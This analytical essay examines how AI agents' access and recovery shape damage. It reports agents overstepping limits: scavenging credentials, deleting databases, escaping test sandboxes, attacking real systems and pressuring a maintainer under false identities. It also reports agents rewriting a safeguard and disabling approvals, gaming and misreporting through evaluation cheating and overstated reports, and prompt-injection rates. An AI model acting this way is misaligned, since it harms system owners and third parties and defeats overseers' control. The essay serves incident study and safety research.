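To measure an agent's reach, a team should search the agent's machine for passwords and tokens and test what each one can do, preferably on a copy of the system. Checking the agent's role in the cloud service isn't enough. If the shop's engineer keeps an administrator's key in an old notes file, that key is part of the agent's reach even if the agent's role is read-only.

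This problem weakens the advice to write narrow roles, but it is another reason to limit agents' access in general. Using a sandbox to hide unrelated files from the agent, or moving the token off the machine, would probably have saved the PocketOS database.

### Harm within the right permissions

An agent can also do serious damage with only the access its job requires. The developer in the July case had asked the agent to repair the database's structure, which required permission to change tables. The mistake was to let it work on the only live copy. Knight Capital's software also caused the firm's losses by using a permission it needed, in its case to trade.

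Suppose the shop lets an agent update prices and nothing else. The agent misplaces a decimal point and lists an $80 jacket at $8, and customers order 50 an hour. If the shop honours the orders, it loses $72 on each. The mistake costs about $600 after ten minutes and $25,200 after seven hours, the detection time in Trellix's survey. Narrowing the agent's role would not help, because its only job is to change prices.

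In this example, the loss depends almost entirely on how soon someone notices. The shop could block any price cut above 30% until a person confirms it, or stop sales of an item when orders suddenly jump. A policy gate could enforce the first rule, so access limits could in principle prevent this loss too, if the team had thought of the rule in advance.

### Which failures become public

Cases become public when they are dramatic and somebody chooses to report them. Suppose agents at many companies make 1,000 mistaken attempts to delete a production database. Narrow permissions block 900 attempts, and the owners quickly restore 90 of the 100 deleted databases. Of the ten owners left with lasting damage, three write about it. The public sees three agents with broad access and three disasters, but not the 900 blocked attempts or the 90 quick recoveries, so it would greatly overestimate how often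 a deletion causes lasting harm.

Larger collections have the same weakness. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells tools for controlling agents and protecting data, so it benefits if companies see such damage as common. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news summary, Cyera started from 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. Cyera found actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. The summary doesn't explain how the 137 relate to the 188.

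Cyera reports that the agents almost always had access to a shell or a code repository. This doesn't show that broad access causes harm, because nearly all coding agents have such access, including the ones that never damage anything. To show that it does, Cyera would need to compare how often agents with and without such access cause harm.

Cyera also estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate assumes that people would have refused, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study did not.

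Deletions may be overrepresented too, since a leak is easier to overlook or keep quiet than a site that has gone down. Deletions make up nearly half of Cyera's cases with actual damage. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the vendor Token Security, 65% of organisations had experienced at least one security incident caused by agents. The most common consequence was exposed data, at 61%, followed by disrupted operations, at 43%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The comparison is loose because the survey and Cyera's collection use different categories.

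Incident counts depend heavily on what a collection includes. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022. Sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands. Those include failed attempts and behaviour that tests were meant to provoke, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Neither count measures how often an agent damages a live system in ordinary work.

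### What incident reports should record

Current incident reports rarely give enough detail to separate the effect of an agent's permissions from the effect of recovery. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI, examined 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Only 24% of the reports fully disclosed the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

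Reports published quickly can also remain wrong. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, and its AI-generated summary still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Thirty hours was roughly how long Crane had waited for an answer about recovery when he wrote his post, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. The entry has categories for industry and type of harm, but none for the agent's permissions or what the company recovered.

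A useful incident report would record the credential the agent used, everything that credential allowed, and whether the team had granted it for the task or the agent had found it elsewhere. It would also record when the agent acted, when someone noticed, and when the system was working again, along with an estimate of the permanent loss. Companies should update the report once recovery is finished.

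Companies should report near misses in the same way, including deletions that a permission blocked and those that someone reversed before customers noticed. They could collect much of this automatically, because cloud services can log rejected requests. Someone would still have to separate dangerous attempts from harmless ones, such as an agent trying to read a file it does not need.

Researchers could then compare similar attempts made under different permissions. If permission scope decides how bad an error is, attempts made with narrow credentials should cause much smaller losses than those made with broad ones, even when backups and detection times are alike. If recovery matters more, losses should vary widely among agents with equally broad access, as they did in the five cases here. Companies should record attempts by engineers and scripts alongside those by agents, because permissions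 alone can't show whether an agent is more likely than an engineer or a script to try to delete a database.

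## Are agents a different kind of holder of authority?

If the shop gives an engineer, a script and an agent the same credential and applies the same checks to them, all three have the same reach. In the risk formula, they can then differ mainly in the number of actions they take, N, and the share of those actions that are harmful, p. Several organisations measured something close to p for agents in 2026, though mostly in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

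### Three causes of the same deletion

An agent might delete `orders-2024` because it wrongly believes it is working on staging. It might overreach, deleting the database to free the disk even though it knows the database is live. Or it might be following an instruction that an outsider planted in the logs. The command history could look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Clearly labeling the production server helps an agent that is confused about where it is, but doesn't stop one that an outsider has manipulated.

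Two of these causes can also affect scripts. Knight Capital's old function ran on an assumption that had stopped being true, and a customer got Tymshare's compiler to overwrite the billing records. But a script can't do more than its author wrote, so overreach separates agents from scripts. It doesn't separate them from employees, who also misread systems, exceed their instructions and fall for tricks. How agents compare with employees depends on how often each of these failures happens.

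Real cases often have more than one of these causes. The PocketOS agent acted on a mistaken belief, a guess that its deletion would affect only staging, and it also overreached by using a token from an unrelated file.

### An AISI test on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had to solve a security challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave them internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do.

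In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 21% is unreliable even as a description of this one test, because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

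The rate is weak evidence of how a coding agent behaves at work, because these agents were ordered to attack something and had no filter to stop them. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no solution within its scope, although AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with a correct prompt. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

OpenAI describes a gap between the authority AISI meant to give the agents and the authority they had. AISI meant them to attack only the simulated networks, and the prompt named several systems as off limits. AISI had provided internet access so that the agents could download tools, but the prompt didn't explain what they were allowed to do with it, and the network didn't restrict whom they could contact. An engineer in the same position would probably have understood the limit without being told,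 and AISI had expected the models to understand it too.

### The simulation with GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulation based on such cases and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September. Other models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. The agent faced a hard security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

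GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (getting harmful code into software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

A clear instruction can evidently reduce p a great deal, though it is still not a limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports an AISI count of 60 in 499 samples, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention the internet, and 2 in 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later in the month, so the rate seems to depend on the version of the test or the way AISI counted.

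Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. An employee might well take the same answer as a yes from a manager, but fewer employees would accept it from a machine.

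These percentages don't transfer to ordinary use either, because the classifiers were off and the task was an attack, as in the earlier test. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were fake. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its surroundings were simulated. However, OpenAI's card notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly concluded that real surroundings were simulated before going out of scope.

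### Three breaches by the laboratories' agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the company's internal security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible. OpenAI intended these agents to have no internet access, but their actual authority included whatever they could take by defeating its controls.

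Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The agents coordinated on a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the breach, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is a reason to be cautious about applying the case to the shop, though the claim comes from the company whose controls had failed.

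Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents, explains that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The testers had authorised attacks on imaginary companies, and the misconfiguration let Claude reach real ones. A further search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no other case as serious. The testers made the original error, and a human tester with the same false briefing could have made the same attack, though a careful tester might have noticed that the targets looked real and stopped to ask.

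In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed both public and non-public files. Help Net Security doesn't report what task the agent had, so it's unclear which of the three causes applies. The case does show that the portal's operators meant to keep some files private and that their protections didn't stop the agent.

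In all three breaches, the agents could do more than somebody had meant to allow. A later AISI test suggests that this gap may widen as models improve. In December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test measured skill on an authorised task, not overreach, and the network had no security staff to respond. But most employees who want to exceed their access lack the skill to defeat a well-protected network, and a company can no longer assume that its agents lack it.

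### Overreach in everyday coding

A simulation in OpenAI's system card is the closest measurement to the shop's situation. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. For each task, it removed the last turn of the conversation, had Astra and Sol each generate a replacement, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitoring model then graded each result's severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

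Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one per 740. Neither received a flag at severity 4, which is reserved for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Milder flags were far more common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Many of these were for reports that overstated what the agent had achieved.

The serious cases OpenAI describes are mostly overreach. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to set up an hourly helper, it switched on every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. In a third case, a user wanted to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that prevented this, as an engineer under the same pressure might have done.

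If the shop's agent took 1,000 such turns a month, Astra's rate would mean one serious overreach about every seven weeks. The real figure could be higher or lower. OpenAI sampled only the last turn of each task, and an agent has more chances to overreach over a whole task. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI says Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so the monitor may miss more. Astra also showed signs of detecting that it was in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but excluding those tasks made little difference to the comparison.

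Although the total number of flags fell with Astra, flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. The same behavior led to PocketOS losing its database.

### Whether newer models overreach less

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability tests. It counts a run as cheating if the model takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. Cheating rates on security tasks were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4.

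OpenAI also tested what its models do after meeting a barrier. In one test, Auto-review had just refused an action, and in another, the environment returned a warning or an access error. The table shows these results alongside the others for OpenAI's models. Blank cells mean the sources give no figure.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
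| Cheats on a security task | AISI | 14.1% | | 12.6% | |
| Completes a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Tries to get past a refusal by Auto-review | OpenAI | | | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access error | OpenAI | | | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in workplace tests | OpenAI | | | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Receives a severe flag in simulated coding | OpenAI | | | 0.135% | 0.063% |

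Astra did better than Sol on every measure except the supply-chain attacks, where it did much worse. This may be because Astra is more careful but also more capable, so it finishes attacks that Sol would have abandoned. OpenAI ran its own test with very hard security problems and planted a shortcut outside the task that agents could use only by breaking into a separate system. But in that test, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that a zero in one test doesn't show that a model will respect other boundaries, and AISI's result supports that warning.

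Astra is also harder to manipulate than Sol. The security company Gray Swan gave attackers 15 attempts per scenario to plant instructions for the model, and the estimated chance that at least one worked fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents came across a message board that encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did.

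For the shop, this suggests that p for ordinary work fell from the older model to the newer one, though the evidence is mostly OpenAI's own. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that newer models stay within their authority. A team that widened its agent's access because of the lower rates could easily lose more from a larger S than it gained from a smaller p.

### What sets agents apart, and what may not

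People who consider agents a different kind of holder of authority point first to how they respond when refused access. A script that gets an access error usually stops. An employee may look for a way around it, but may also wonder why the barrier is there, and knows that the company can dismiss them. Sol worked around 64% of the warnings in OpenAI's test. It can do so in seconds, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it. Questioning an agent afterwards also helps less than it should. Axios reports that models in AISI's tests often failed to admit cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

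They also argue that a company's agents can all share one flaw. Suppose the shop has 100 agents, or 100 engineers, and each has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake this month. Either group makes one such mistake on average, so the risk formula treats them alike. The spread can be very different. If ρ is the correlation between any two holders' mistakes, the number of mistakes among n holders has:

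**variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]**

If ρ is 0, the standard deviation is about one mistake, and the shop will almost never see five in the same month. If ρ is 1, the standard deviation is about ten. In 99 months out of 100, no agent makes the mistake, and in the other month all 100 make it at once, while the shop has only one person who knows how to restore a database. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because they work on different tasks and the same model can choose differently each time. Agents can also pass a bad idea to one another, as they did in AISI's test and on the message board at OpenAI.

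The opposing view is that none of this is new. GitLab's engineer and Knight's staff improvised under pressure and made things worse. Employees borrow colleagues' passwords, copy customer data to their laptops and switch off tests to meet a deadline. Copies of a script share flaws even more completely than agents do, because they all run the same code. The rates above also cover only agents. Without knowing how many engineers would work around the same access errors, nobody can say whether 19% is reckless or better than average. Most of the errors in that test were low-stakes, and an engineer who finds a way around one may even be praised.

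Both readings are partly right, because each trait that worries critics of agents appears in some older holder of access, but no older holder has them all. An agent improvises like an employee and exists in many copies like a script. Companies manage employees through trust, supervision and the threat of dismissal, and they manage scripts by testing code that doesn't change. Neither method fits an agent well, which is a good reason to give agents their own narrower roles even if their p turns out to be no higher than an engineer's. Whether it is higher is an open question.

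### The comparison that would decide it

Researchers could answer the question by giving engineers and agents the same tasks, instructions and role on a copy of a company's system. Each task would contain one planted difficulty. The production server could have a misleading name, to test for mistaken beliefs. The system could block a necessary step but leave a slower, permitted way to finish, to test for overreach. A log entry could contain a false instruction from a stranger, to test for manipulation. Scripts could serve as a baseline, but only for repairs that somebody had already written down.

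Graders would see the actions but not who took them. They would record whether the participant exceeded the task, asked first, or stopped, and how much damage the action would have done on the real system. All participants would need the same way to ask for help, and a person would need to answer them, because an automated reply helped lead Astra astray.

Planting difficulties in the tasks keeps the study to a practical size. If engineers exceeded their authority in 5% of these tasks and agents in 10%, about 435 tasks per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somewhat more tasks would be needed if each engineer did several. In ordinary work, distinguishing Astra's rate of severe flags from one twice as high would take about 37,000 tasks per group. The study would probably underestimate both groups' rates, because engineers who know they are in a study will behave better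 than usual, and agents that recognise a test may too.

If the two groups had similar rates on all three difficulties, the access-control view would be right about p, and a company's main concern would be how many more actions its agents take. If agents did worse only after a refusal, the company could send every refused action to a person before the agent tries anything else. The researchers should also check whether the agents all failed on the same tasks while the engineers failed on different ones, because two groups with the same average failure rate could have very different chances of many failures in the same month. The researchers would have to repeat the agents' half of the study for each new model, but they could use the engineers' results for years.
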